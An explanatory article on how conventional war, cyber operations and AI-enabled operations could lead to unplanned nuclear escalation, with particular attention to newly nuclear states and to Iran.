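# Inadvertent nuclear escalation: new nuclear states, cyber attacks and AI-enabled operations

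## What inadvertent nuclear escalation is

Inadvertent nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional war (one fought without nuclear weapons) becomes a nuclear war that neither side planned. In an invented example, two nuclear-armed neighbours are fighting over a border province. The first state keeps losing aircraft to missiles guided by a large enemy radar, so its air force disables the radar. The same radar also watches the approaches to the second state's nuclear missile bases. Officers at those bases can no longer see what is approaching, and they know that an enemy who wanted to destroy the missiles would begin by disabling the radar. On their advice, the second state's leaders send the missiles out of their garrisons and tell the crews to prepare to fire. The first state's satellites then photograph the nuclear missiles on the road.

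The air force in this story did what it meant to do, but it provoked a reaction that its planners had not considered. No equipment failed, and nobody disobeyed an order.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold, a line that at least one participant considers significant. A state's nuclear threshold is the point at which it would use nuclear weapons, whether or not it has announced that point. Because thresholds exist in the minds of leaders and officers, one side can cross the other's threshold without knowing it. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) use the customary division of escalation into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental.

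Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that an act will cross a threshold and goes ahead because it expects to gain. Germany's leaders did this in 1917 when they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. They hoped to strangle the British war economy, and they accepted that the United States might enter the war.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side deliberately takes an action that crosses the other side's threshold without expecting it to. In the autumn of 1950, US-led United Nations forces in Korea drove north across the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, and on towards the Chinese border. US leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would fight, but too subtly, and their army reversed the course of the war. US commanders had to guess within weeks where China's threshold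 lay. Historians assumed for decades that the approach to the border had crossed it, but Chinese records later suggested that the threshold had been the 38th parallel itself.

Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. If the air force in the invented case had hit the radar while aiming at a bridge, the same events would count as accidental escalation.

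Distinguishing these kinds of escalation matters because each calls for different prevention. Threats of retaliation can discourage a government from escalating on purpose, and better equipment and discipline make accidents rarer, but neither helps much with a planner who does not know that a threshold is near. In practice, the kinds also overlap. A sequence is inadvertent because of the step that started it, but a nuclear launch at its end would itself be a deliberate order, perhaps based on a false picture of events. For this reason, Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, rejects a clean split between deliberate and inadvertent nuclear use.

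### Posen's three causes

During the Cold War, policymakers worried that malfunctioning weapons, false alarms or unauthorised acts by officers could start a nuclear war (Foreign Affairs, 2024). The political scientist Barry Posen examined how ordinary military operations could start one even if they went according to plan. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) considers NATO's northern flank. In a conventional war, NATO navies would have gone north to fight Soviet submarines, in waters where the Soviet Union also kept its ballistic-missile submarines. NATO aircraft would meanwhile have attacked Soviet air-defence radars. With both their warning network and their most survivable nuclear weapons shrinking, Soviet leaders could have wondered whether a US nuclear strike was coming.

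*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) extended the argument to the whole European front and described nuclear pressure as "a natural accompaniment of land, naval, or air warfare". The book includes a chapter on the air war and an appendix that models how aircraft suppress enemy air defences, as in the invented case. Posen traced the danger to the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine.

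The security dilemma, an idea the political scientist Robert Jervis made famous, is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Other states can seldom tell from a state's weapons what it intends. A navy that hunts submarines to protect its convoys looks, from the other side, much like one that hunts them to remove a nuclear deterrent. Johnson adds that when the threatened state responds with alerts or harsh language, the first state does not see its own act as a provocation, so it takes the response for unprovoked hostility and reacts in turn.

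The fog of war, a phrase associated with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion caused by late, partial and false information. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson describes three of its effects. Commanders lose some control over their own units, so a campaign may go further than leaders intended. They find it harder to tell an offensive move from a defensive one. They also grow more afraid of a surprise attack, which makes them more likely to assume the worst when a report is ambiguous.

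Offensive doctrine creates opportunities for these misreadings. Officers who plan to win by striking early and deep will target radars, command posts and communication links. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observed in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that China, Russia and the United States were all developing such plans for conventional war. He also showed how a defensive aim can lead to such a plan. NATO kept only small forces in and around the Baltic states and relied on rapid reinforcement to defend them. To give the reinforcements time to arrive, the United States would probably have to strike deep inside Russia, including at command and communication systems. A larger garrison would provoke Russia in peacetime but would reduce the need for those strikes in a war.

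Posen was analysing a war that never took place, and no conventional war between nuclear-armed states has yet ended in nuclear use. The theory therefore rests mainly on the study of forces and plans, and partly on non-nuclear history that is itself contested. Political scientists still disagree, for example, about whether mobilisation plans drew Europe into the First World War. Posen nonetheless thought the logic general enough to warn that small and medium nuclear powers would not easily achieve stable balances.

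### Nuclear command and entanglement

The invented radar mattered because it belonged to both the air-defence network and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that give warning, support decisions and carry launch orders. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions for the US NC3 system: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them.

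Warning begins with radars and satellites around the world, which detect missiles, aircraft and events in space. Analysts combine these data with intelligence, and operators confirm what their displays show by speaking to the sensor sites. A senior commander then assesses the likelihood that an attack is under way. The designers want two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that one fault cannot produce a convincing false alarm. These are typically an infrared satellite that detects the heat of a launch and a radar that tracks the missile in flight. The assessment goes by emergency conference to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the president can order nuclear use. The order passes through a command centre in the Pentagon, or through airborne command posts if the centre is gone, to missile crews, submarines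 and bombers.

Some of the links are ordinary ones: telephone lines, undersea cables, commercial satellites. Here entanglement begins. Entanglement means the ties between nuclear and non-nuclear forces that let a non-nuclear attack weaken a nuclear force. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe several forms of it:

- Non-nuclear weapons can now reach nuclear targets. Precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and perhaps cyber weapons threaten radars, satellites and launchers that once had mainly nuclear attack to fear.
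- Some weapons are dual-use, meaning that they serve nuclear and non-nuclear missions. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can take either warhead, and an enemy who sees one on a road cannot tell which it carries.
- Warning and communication systems are dual-use as well. US early-warning satellites look for a nuclear strike and also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space.
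- Nuclear and non-nuclear forces share bases. Some US and Russian ports are home to submarines with nuclear weapons and submarines without them.

Acton calls the typical danger an "incidental attack," in which a belligerent hits a dual-use system to hamper the enemy's conventional operations and, in doing so, also degrades the enemy's nuclear command. Cost-cutting after the Cold War increased this danger in the United States by removing backup systems.

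### Acton's three mechanisms

Whether an incidental attack leads to nuclear use depends on what the attacked state's leaders conclude from it. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, set out three mechanisms that differ in what those leaders believe. Crisis instability was familiar from the Cold War, while misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window were new.

Crisis instability starts when a government doubts that its nuclear force would survive a first strike. Chinese and Russian officials have long had this worry about the United States. They now also fear that non-nuclear strikes could destroy much of their nuclear force and that US missile defences could intercept the missiles that survived. In a conventional war, US forces might attack a dual-use radar or hunt submarines in waters where nuclear-armed ones also patrol. They might even destroy a nuclear missile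 that they mistook for a conventional one, though that step would be accidental. The government under attack could conclude that the United States is dismantling its deterrent and feel use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them or the means to order their use.

A threatened state need not fire at once. Acton and colleagues expect Russia's leaders first to disperse mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats, any of which US officials could mistake for preparations to strike. If Russia lost its early-warning satellites, its commanders might start the launch sequence so that they could fire at very short notice if its ground radars also failed. In the extreme case, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. China has a no-first-use pledge to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack.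 Chinese commanders who meant to keep that pledge could still disperse their missiles for safety, which would look much the same from above as preparing to strike.

Misinterpreted warning does not depend on a fear of being disarmed, so it applies even to the United States, whose leaders are fairly confident that their weapons would survive. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gave the example of Russia attacking US early-warning satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles could get past missile defences in Europe. Because the same satellites would warn of a nuclear attack on the United States, US leaders could wrongly conclude that one was about to begin.

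The damage-limitation window can lead to escalation even if US leaders expect no imminent nuclear attack. US strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting those that are launched. These operations need excellent sensors and communications, especially to find mobile missiles. If an enemy starts destroying those systems during a conventional war, US leaders may fear that unless they act soon, they will have lost the ability to limit damage by the time the war turns nuclear. They might bomb anti-satellite weapons deeper inside enemy territory than they had struck before, or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

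Acton agrees that damage limitation against Russia or China would almost certainly fail, and added a preface to the article to say so. The mechanism could still operate, because it requires only that leaders in a large war be reluctant to abandon the option, and political leaders may not know how poor it is. This is a claim about psychology under pressure, which the design of satellites cannot confirm. The technical half of the argument is better supported, at least for the United States, which openly acknowledges that its warning systems are dual-use. Acton thinks similar risks are highly likely between nuclear rivals outside the US-Russian and US-Chinese pairs, but has not studied how entangled their forces are. The seriousness of the problem is also disputed, and in 2018 Acton and colleagues found that few people in China or Russia regarded inadvertent escalation as a serious risk.

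### What cyber operations add

After a cyber operation, the owner of the targeted system may be unsure whether anything has happened, what the operation was for and who did it, whereas the owner of a destroyed radar at least knows that an attack has happened. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) examines the consequences of this uncertainty for nuclear forces.

Cyber espionage means entering a network to collect information, and a cyber attack means entering it to disrupt, alter or destroy. Governments have good defensive reasons to spy on an enemy's nuclear network during a crisis, since they want to know whether a launch is coming. But a victim that finds the intruder's software needs time to work out what it can do, and may have to make decisions before it knows. Even if analysts quickly establish that the software can only collect data, the victim may not be reassured.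 The weakness that let the software in is still there, and someone could use it for an attack. The stolen data might also reveal where mobile missiles are. The victim also knows for certain that a defence has failed, whereas it would never find out in time that its camouflage had failed.

Software aimed only at a network that supports conventional forces may also spread into one that supports nuclear forces. Planners can estimate how far a bomb might miss, but this spread is harder to predict because they seldom know every connection between an enemy's networks and usually cannot rehearse an operation against the real target. Dual-use systems make such spread more likely. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has delivery systems that can carry nuclear or non-nuclear weapons, and each system is a possible point of contact between the two sets of networks. Physically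 separating a network from all others helps but does not guarantee isolation.

A third party's intrusion can also cause escalation. Several states may be probing the same nuclear network at once, and a government that discovers an intrusion during a confrontation will suspect its opponent. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered a break-in to US military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers in the United States, Israel and Canada. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the episode is evidence of misattribution but not of the escalation that might follow it. Strategists call it catalytic escalation when an outsider's act intensifies a conflict. Acton regards the Cold War version, in which China would secretly provoke a US-Soviet nuclear war, as absurd, but finds an unintended version plausible now.

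Suspicion of a cyber attack can contribute to inadvertent escalation even when there has been no intrusion. A skilled attack might stay hidden until a launch order failed to go through, so a government that thinks its enemy is highly skilled may believe it is under attack without any sign of one. If an ageing computer breaks down, its operators have a motive to report sabotage because they would otherwise take the blame. In peacetime, the same fear might lead a state to remove electronic locks from its weapons in case an enemy could use the locks against it, or to adopt delegation, which means giving subordinates authority to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions. Both steps protect the ability to retaliate but make an unauthorised launch easier.

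### Where AI enters

Artificial intelligence can affect these mechanisms from four places. An AI-enabled operation here means a military, cyber or information operation in which AI selects, plans, advises or acts.

Inside NC3, AI can provide decision support by helping to detect threats, sort warnings or propose options for a human who decides. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without scrutiny, and about models that give no intelligible reason for a recommendation. A machine may calculate very accurately where a missile will land but misjudge why a government fired it. How much an error matters depends on how quickly a state can launch its weapons. Russia and the United States keep weapons that crews can launch within minutes on warning of an attack, while a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has longer to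 discover a mistake.

AI used in conventional targeting can help to find, track and strike military forces, including the mobile launchers and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation. According to the SIPRI paper, large and varied arsenals would probably stay survivable in the near term, while small ones might become more vulnerable. As in Acton's account of crisis instability, the risk comes from a state's fear of losing its nuclear forces, so an AI system could raise that risk before it had found any hidden missiles.

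AI can make cyber operations faster or more sophisticated, for both attackers and defenders. Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine an AI-assisted attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, in which the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were the target. Acton described this kind of misinterpretation in 2018, but in this scenario there is less time to investigate.

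The fourth place is the information that leaders see, which extends well beyond NC3. AI may summarise the intelligence that a president reads about a conventional battle, and its wording can suggest more hostility than the facts support. Outsiders can also use AI to plant false information. Johnson cites the 2018 false alert that warned people in Hawaii, by mobile phone, of an incoming ballistic missile, and suggests that an enemy or a third party could deliberately spread a similar alarm during a crisis. He concedes that the effect of such a campaign on leaders in a nuclear crisis is untested.

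Making AI more reliable addresses only part of the danger in these four places. It reduces warning-system errors that may frighten a system's owner, but a targeting system frightens the enemy more the better it works.

### Doctrine and vague thresholds

If the second state in the invented case had announced that it would treat the loss of that radar as an attack on its nuclear forces, the first might have left the radar alone. Governments rarely make such exact statements. A nuclear doctrine is the set of principles governing why a state plans to use nuclear weapons, against which targets, in response to what, and on whose order. Declaratory policy is what the state says publicly about when it would use them. In the United States, the president issues directives, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn them into planning guidance, and the public sees a periodic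 Nuclear Posture Review. Foreign planners therefore see only part of US policy, and even the full set of documents would not show them what a president would decide in a given crisis.

States have sound reasons to leave the threshold vague. If a state announces an exact line, an enemy learns how much it can safely do without crossing it. The announcement also commits the state's leader in advance, and if the enemy crosses the line and nothing follows, the leader's next threat will be less credible. Announcing that the loss of one radar could lead to nuclear war would also reveal how much depends on that radar.

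Uncertainty itself can also deter. Johnson argues that fear of how an adversary might react generally restrains governments from escalating more than any calculation of military losses does. The 2025 article *Conflicts that leave something to chance* develops a related idea in a formal model where a conventional war carries some risk of becoming a nuclear exchange that nobody chose. The model implies that accounting for this risk may raise or lower the amount states need to spend on conventional forces to deter an attack. A government that relies on this risk for deterrence has a reason not to eliminate it entirely.

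Vagueness about the nuclear threshold discourages a planned attack, but it also hides the threshold from an enemy planner who would have avoided crossing it. Sometimes the threshold doesn't exist yet, because leaders may not know how they would react to the loss of a satellite, or to an intruder in a warning network, until it happens. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn arranged escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from minor crises up to all-out nuclear war. Johnson argues that adversaries today have no shared understanding of where AI-enhanced weapons belong on that ladder.

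## Why a newly nuclear state may have a different threshold

A newly nuclear state is one in the first years or decades after acquiring nuclear weapons, while its forces, command and doctrine are still forming. India and Pakistan have been newly nuclear since their tests of May 1998, and North Korea since its first test in October 2006. India had exploded a device in 1974 but then moved slowly and deployed no nuclear weapons for years, as Acton recounts in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*. The term also covers any state that acquires nuclear weapons next. Iran, at war with the United States since February 2026, is the obvious candidate.

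Outsiders cannot observe the nuclear thresholds of new nuclear states, but they can infer from the conditions in which young nuclear forces operate that these thresholds may differ from those of the older powers. Under those conditions, an act that Washington or Moscow would treat as a serious military loss could look to a new nuclear state like the start of a disarming attack.

### Few weapons, little warning and a stronger enemy

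A single night of conventional bombing might disarm a state with ten warheads at three bases, whereas an attacker would have to find nearly all the warheads of a state with several hundred on submarines, trucks and aircraft. Losing two launchers in a border war could remove a fifth of the smaller state's deterrent. Small forces also tend to depend on one kind of delivery system. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that if a state relies only on aircraft, one cyber attack on how they navigate or receive orders could endanger the whole force. Governments also tend to be pessimistic about whether their own arsenals would survive and optimistic about whether their adversaries' would, according to Acton. A small force may therefore look more fragile to its owners than to an enemy planning a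 campaign nearby.

Warning is usually poor as well. A new nuclear state is unlikely to have early-warning satellites, and a neighbour's missiles can arrive within minutes. The new state's leaders can either trust that enough weapons will survive a first strike or act on earlier and vaguer signs, such as enemy tanker aircraft taking off or the loss of contact with a regional headquarters. An enemy can easily cross a threshold that depends on such signs, because it cannot know which ones matter.

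A state with few analysts and few sources inside the enemy's government cannot quickly tell whether the enemy bombed a relay station because of its nuclear role or because the local army also used it. The enemy, in turn, cannot plan its bombing to avoid a nuclear command post it has not identified. Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons without acknowledging them, and even states that announce their weapons hide where they keep them and how they would order their use.

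A hotline lets one government ask the other what a strike was for. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test, because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. New nuclear rivals may have no hotline, or one that neither side trusts or has used in a crisis.

The remaining condition, a conventionally stronger enemy, may matter most. A state that expects to lose an ordinary war may plan to use nuclear weapons to stop the enemy's advance, so conventional fighting alone could cross its threshold. Acton describes Pakistan's emphasis on short-range missiles, including battlefield weapons, as an attempt to offset India's conventional strength. A stronger enemy can also attack the nuclear force itself without using nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank,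 Kroenig and Rosenstein recommend that the United States keep its adversaries' leaders, nuclear forces and command systems under threat of attack. They argue that this deters authoritarian governments, which value those things most, and could limit the damage if deterrence failed. To a leader with ten weapons, the same policy looks like preparation for a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order nuclear use.

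A new nuclear state can fix some of these weaknesses over time by buying radars, opening a hotline and learning how its officers behave on alert. But owning nuclear weapons for longer will not make Pakistan's economy catch up with India's. Britain and France also have small arsenals, but they have decades of practice and a powerful ally. Arguments about "new" nuclear states are therefore partly about the effects of being weak.

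### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise, two demands that are in tension. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that deterrence needs both. An enemy need not fear weapons that might fail when the order comes, and it gains nothing by respecting limits if the weapons might go off anyway.

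Most measures that help prevent an unauthorised or accidental launch make it harder to launch under attack, and vice versa. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles makes an unauthorised launch very difficult, but a sudden attack could destroy the warheads in storage or cut the road between the two sites. A state that keeps missiles assembled and crews ready can fire under attack, but it depends on each crew's judgement and on equipment working properly to prevent a launch it did not order.

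In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described two broad ways to control nuclear weapons, assertive and delegative command. Under assertive command, political leaders keep physical or technical control of the weapons until the last moment, through separate storage, codes or a separate organisation that guards the warheads. Under delegative command, military officers have usable weapons and the authority to fire them in stated conditions. In Feaver's account, the choice depends largely on how vulnerable the arsenal is and how far political leaders trust their officers. Governments tend to delegate if an enemy could destroy the arsenal quickly, and to keep control if they fear a coup or a reckless general.

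A new nuclear state can face both pressures at once. Its few weapons are vulnerable, and no nuclear crisis has tested its civil-military relations. The president does not know whether a missile brigade that lost contact would wait for orders, and the brigade commander may not know who inherits the president's authority. The older powers reduced the conflict between these pressures with technology, including electronic locks that keep a weapon unusable until the crew enters a code. Without such locks, a government has to rely on guards and distance.

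One compromise is to keep assertive command in peacetime and delegate launch authority in a crisis, but the change is dangerous because an enemy may mistake it for preparation to strike. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law instead provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents in the United States, argued in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) that civilian oversight partly corrects certain habits of professional militaries, such as a preference for offensive plans and a reluctance to report mistakes. That correction may be missing where the military runs the government, or runs the nuclear force without civilian supervision.

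### Narang's three regional postures

How a state resolves the always/never problem also depends on what it wants the weapons to do. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorted the strategies of the nuclear powers other than the two superpowers into three postures. A posture, in Narang's sense, covers a state's weapons, how it commands them and what it lets others know about them.

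- A catalytic posture aims to bring in a powerful patron. The state keeps a few weapons, often unacknowledged, and threatens to reveal or prepare them if its patron does not step in to protect it. Narang places South Africa here, along with Israel until about 1991 and Pakistan in the 1980s. (The name has nothing to do with outsiders who provoke a war, as in catalytic escalation.)
- Assured retaliation aims to deter nuclear attack. The state hides or protects its weapons so that some will survive, keeps tight control over them and accepts a delay before it replies. China and India are the main examples.
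- Asymmetric escalation aims to deter conventional attack by threatening nuclear use early in a war. France adopted this posture during the Cold War, and Pakistan has held it since 1998.

Narang also proposed an explanation for how states choose a posture. A state with a reliable patron can adopt a catalytic posture. Without a patron, a state that borders a conventionally superior enemy tends towards asymmetric escalation. A state under less pressure usually settles on assured retaliation, especially if its leaders distrust the military or have little money to spend.

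The threshold depends on the state's posture. A state with a catalytic posture may assemble a weapon during a crisis mainly so that its patron's satellites will see it, but its enemy may see it too and assume that a nuclear strike is coming. Assured retaliation gives the highest threshold, provided that the state's leaders still believe their weapons and command links will survive. Asymmetric escalation gives the lowest, because the threat is credible only if commanders can use the weapons before the enemy's army overruns them, which encourages leaders to delegate launch authority. Narang found that asymmetric escalation also deterred conventional attack best. A weak state therefore has reason to accept the risks in its command system, and outsiders who advise it to store its warheads more safely are in effect asking it to give up some protection.

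### When the command channel may have failed

The effect of a suspected cyber attack on a small arsenal can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose that a state has N weapons and that each survives an enemy's first strike with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. Every launch order travels through one command channel, which has failed with probability c. The state cannot retaliate if the channel has failed, or if the channel works but no weapon has survived. The chance that it cannot retaliate is

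c + (1 − c) × 0.8^N.

With ten weapons, 0.8^10 is about 0.11. If the leader estimates c at 0.01, the chance of being unable to retaliate is about 12%. Then technicians find malware in the command network but cannot tell what it does, and the leader's estimate of c rises to 0.3. The chance of being unable to retaliate is now about 38%, although no weapon has moved and the malware may have damaged nothing.

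| Command arrangement | 10 weapons | 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, c = 0.01 | 12% | 1% |
| One channel, c = 0.3 | 38% | 30% |
| Two independent channels, each with c = 0.3 | 19% | 9% |
| Crews can fire without a central order | 11% | almost 0% |

With a hundred weapons, something will almost certainly survive the first strike, but with c at 0.3 the result can never fall below 30%, however many weapons the state builds. For the larger arsenal, the result rises from 1% to 30%, about the same increase as for the smaller one. The older nuclear powers are safer in this respect chiefly because they have several ways of sending an order.

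A second channel halves the danger for the ten-weapon state only if the two fail independently. If both run the same software, whatever disabled one may also have disabled the other, and the leader is back at 38%. Redundancy also costs money and, as Lindsay notes, gives the people who run the system more to process.

Delegating the authority to fire removes the dependence on the channel but raises the risk of unauthorised use. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each crew with this authority has a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing wrongly during a crisis. With ten crews the total risk is about 1%, and with a hundred it is nearly 10%. On these numbers, delegation seems to add the least risk for the state with the smallest arsenal.

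Even if the formula gives a 38% chance that the deterrent has failed, a leader has no reason to start a nuclear war against a stronger enemy without also believing that an attack is coming. Use-or-lose pressure requires both beliefs. A conventional war can lead the leader to expect an attack, so the same malware is more dangerous in wartime than in peacetime. Lindsay adds that a leader who discovers that the command system is failing might equally conclude that the war is going badly and settle.

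Lindsay considers the most dangerous pathway to be one in which the target never learns of the intrusion. An attacker who has secretly disabled an enemy's nuclear command cannot use that success as a threat, because revealing it would let the enemy repair the system. In the example, the defender still believes that c is 0.01 and refuses to back down, while the attacker believes that c is close to 1 and sees little to fear. Both therefore have a reason to stand firm, which removes the bargain that would normally end the crisis. The attacker may also be wrong about how well the operation worked.

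Lindsay worries most about a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a stronger nuclear power with skilled cyber forces. North Korea against the United States is one example, and Iran against Israel could become another. Lindsay stresses that all of these routes to nuclear war are very unlikely.

### How the design of the network matters

Every nuclear state chooses how to structure its networks, and the single channel in the example is a simple case of that choice. Schneider argues that most writing on cyber operations and nuclear stability overlooks this choice, and uses network theory to examine it. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors, headquarters and launchers, and the links between them. A hub is a node with many links. A network with many small nodes and many alternative paths, like the internet, can keep working after losing a large share of its nodes, while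 one with a few large hubs and few paths can collapse after losing one or two. Governments still choose hubs for nuclear command because they are cheaper and faster, and because they make it easier to prevent an unauthorised order.

Schneider combines this distinction with entanglement and proposes a different danger for each combination:

| | Few hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
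| Separate from conventional networks | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |
| Entangled with conventional networks | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |

Separate central hubs encourage deliberate escalation because they reduce uncertainty. An attacker who can reach the hub knows that it serves nuclear forces and can expect one successful operation to do lasting damage, so a first strike looks more promising. The owner of an exposed hub has a reason to fire before losing it. Schneider writes that a "burgeoning nuclear state like North Korea" might need only a small nudge to escalate.

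Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces creates uncertainty. If they share a few hubs, the main danger is that an attack on conventional forces also hits nuclear command. If they share a dense, complicated network, losing one node matters less, but mistakes are more likely because neither side fully understands how the parts depend on one another.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks therefore solves only part of the problem. It makes an inadvertent attack less likely but gives a determined attacker a more distinct target. Only a network that is both separate and redundant avoids this, and few new nuclear states could afford one at the start. The early American system had one central hub connected by telephone lines and short-range radio. A poor state that builds the same kind of system today will probably run it over lines its army already uses. Schneider expects inadvertent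 nuclear use under this combination of a central hub and shared lines.

Schneider judges that harmful operations would most likely falsify data and leave the equipment running. Large centres that use machine learning to combine reports from many sensors are especially exposed, because operators who don't understand how the software works out its results may distrust all of them after finding one false report. This weakness mainly affects advanced militaries. A new nuclear state with two radars and a switchboard has little data to corrupt, but it also has nothing to check a suspicious report against.

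These hypotheses come from theory and from public information about mostly American systems. No one has compared the command networks of young nuclear states, which keep them secret. The record of cyber operations is also more reassuring than the theory. Schneider's review of statistical studies, surveys and wargames, some of them Schneider's own, finds no general link between cyber operations and more violent crises. But few of those cases involved an attack on nuclear command during a war.

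### The case that new nuclear states become cautious

Kenneth Waltz, an influential international relations theorist, thought the danger of new nuclear states was exaggerated. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that leaders need very little information or sophistication to understand what a nuclear war would do to them. Governments start conventional wars because they hope to win with tolerable losses, and nuclear weapons make that hope hard to sustain. Waltz thought a small force was enough to deter an attack, because the attacker would have to be nearly certain of destroying all of it.

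The invented numbers also support this argument. An enemy who attacks ten weapons, each with a 0.2 chance of surviving, faces an 89% chance that at least one survives. Even if the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that the command channel has failed, the risk of retaliation is 62%. Few governments would accept those odds for a border province. The owner of the weapons worries about the 38% chance that it could not retaliate, so if both sides are cautious, the crisis ends without a nuclear launch.

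Sagan replied to Waltz that this logic describes a single rational decision-maker, whereas the risk lies in the organisations that carry out decisions. Caution also does not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the attacker does not know that a threshold is near.

Statistical studies have examined whether new nuclear states behave differently. Michael Horowitz, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009), used a standard data set of militarised disputes, which records threats, displays and uses of force between states. He found that the behaviour of a nuclear state and its opponents depended on how long the state had owned the weapons. States in their early nuclear years had more conflict-prone records, and this pattern moderated as they gained experience. Horowitz attributes the change to learning, both by the states that hold the weapons and by those that face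 them.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller were more sceptical about how much nuclear weapons change. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) re-examined an earlier result, which implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller traced that figure to a statistical method unsuited to a category with almost no wars. With more suitable methods, they found no significant difference in the risk of war when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons. Pairs in which only one state had them did have more low-level conflict, apparently because states widened their interests after acquiring the weapons.

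Neither study can settle whether new nuclear states have a different threshold for using nuclear weapons, because both measure how often states get into disputes. A state might start more disputes in its early nuclear years and still have a very high nuclear threshold, or avoid disputes and have a low one. The results also depend heavily on a few unusual pairs of states, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and the data end at about the turn of the century, before North Korea's first test. The only use of nuclear weapons in war began three weeks after the world's first nuclear test, but the United States was attacking an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

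A more practical objection to the pessimists is that simple command systems are hard to hack. If a leader sends orders by courier or over a buried cable on home territory, a foreign cyber force may be unable to reach them. Schneider ranks cables as the most secure link, because an attacker needs physical access, and considers command centres the hardest targets. Lindsay points out that an operation against nuclear command would need long reconnaissance, software written for that one target and rehearsal, and that only a few intelligence services could attempt it. Digital modernisation makes a force faster and better informed, but it may also remove the protection that a young arsenal gets from its simplicity.

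A simple system still has weaknesses. A bomb can cut a cable, a courier may arrive too late, and the state may wrongly suspect an intrusion even if the system is offline.

### Iran as a state that might arm under attack

Iran had no known nuclear weapon in early December 2026. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that before the bombing began, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90%. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons, the same number as in the invented example.

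On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The 60% uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped, but inspectors cannot confirm either point. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* described a confidential IAEA report on another enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

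The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reported that the IAEA's assessment of the programme had barely changed after three months of war. A June agreement to stop the fighting collapsed within weeks, and the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes in December.

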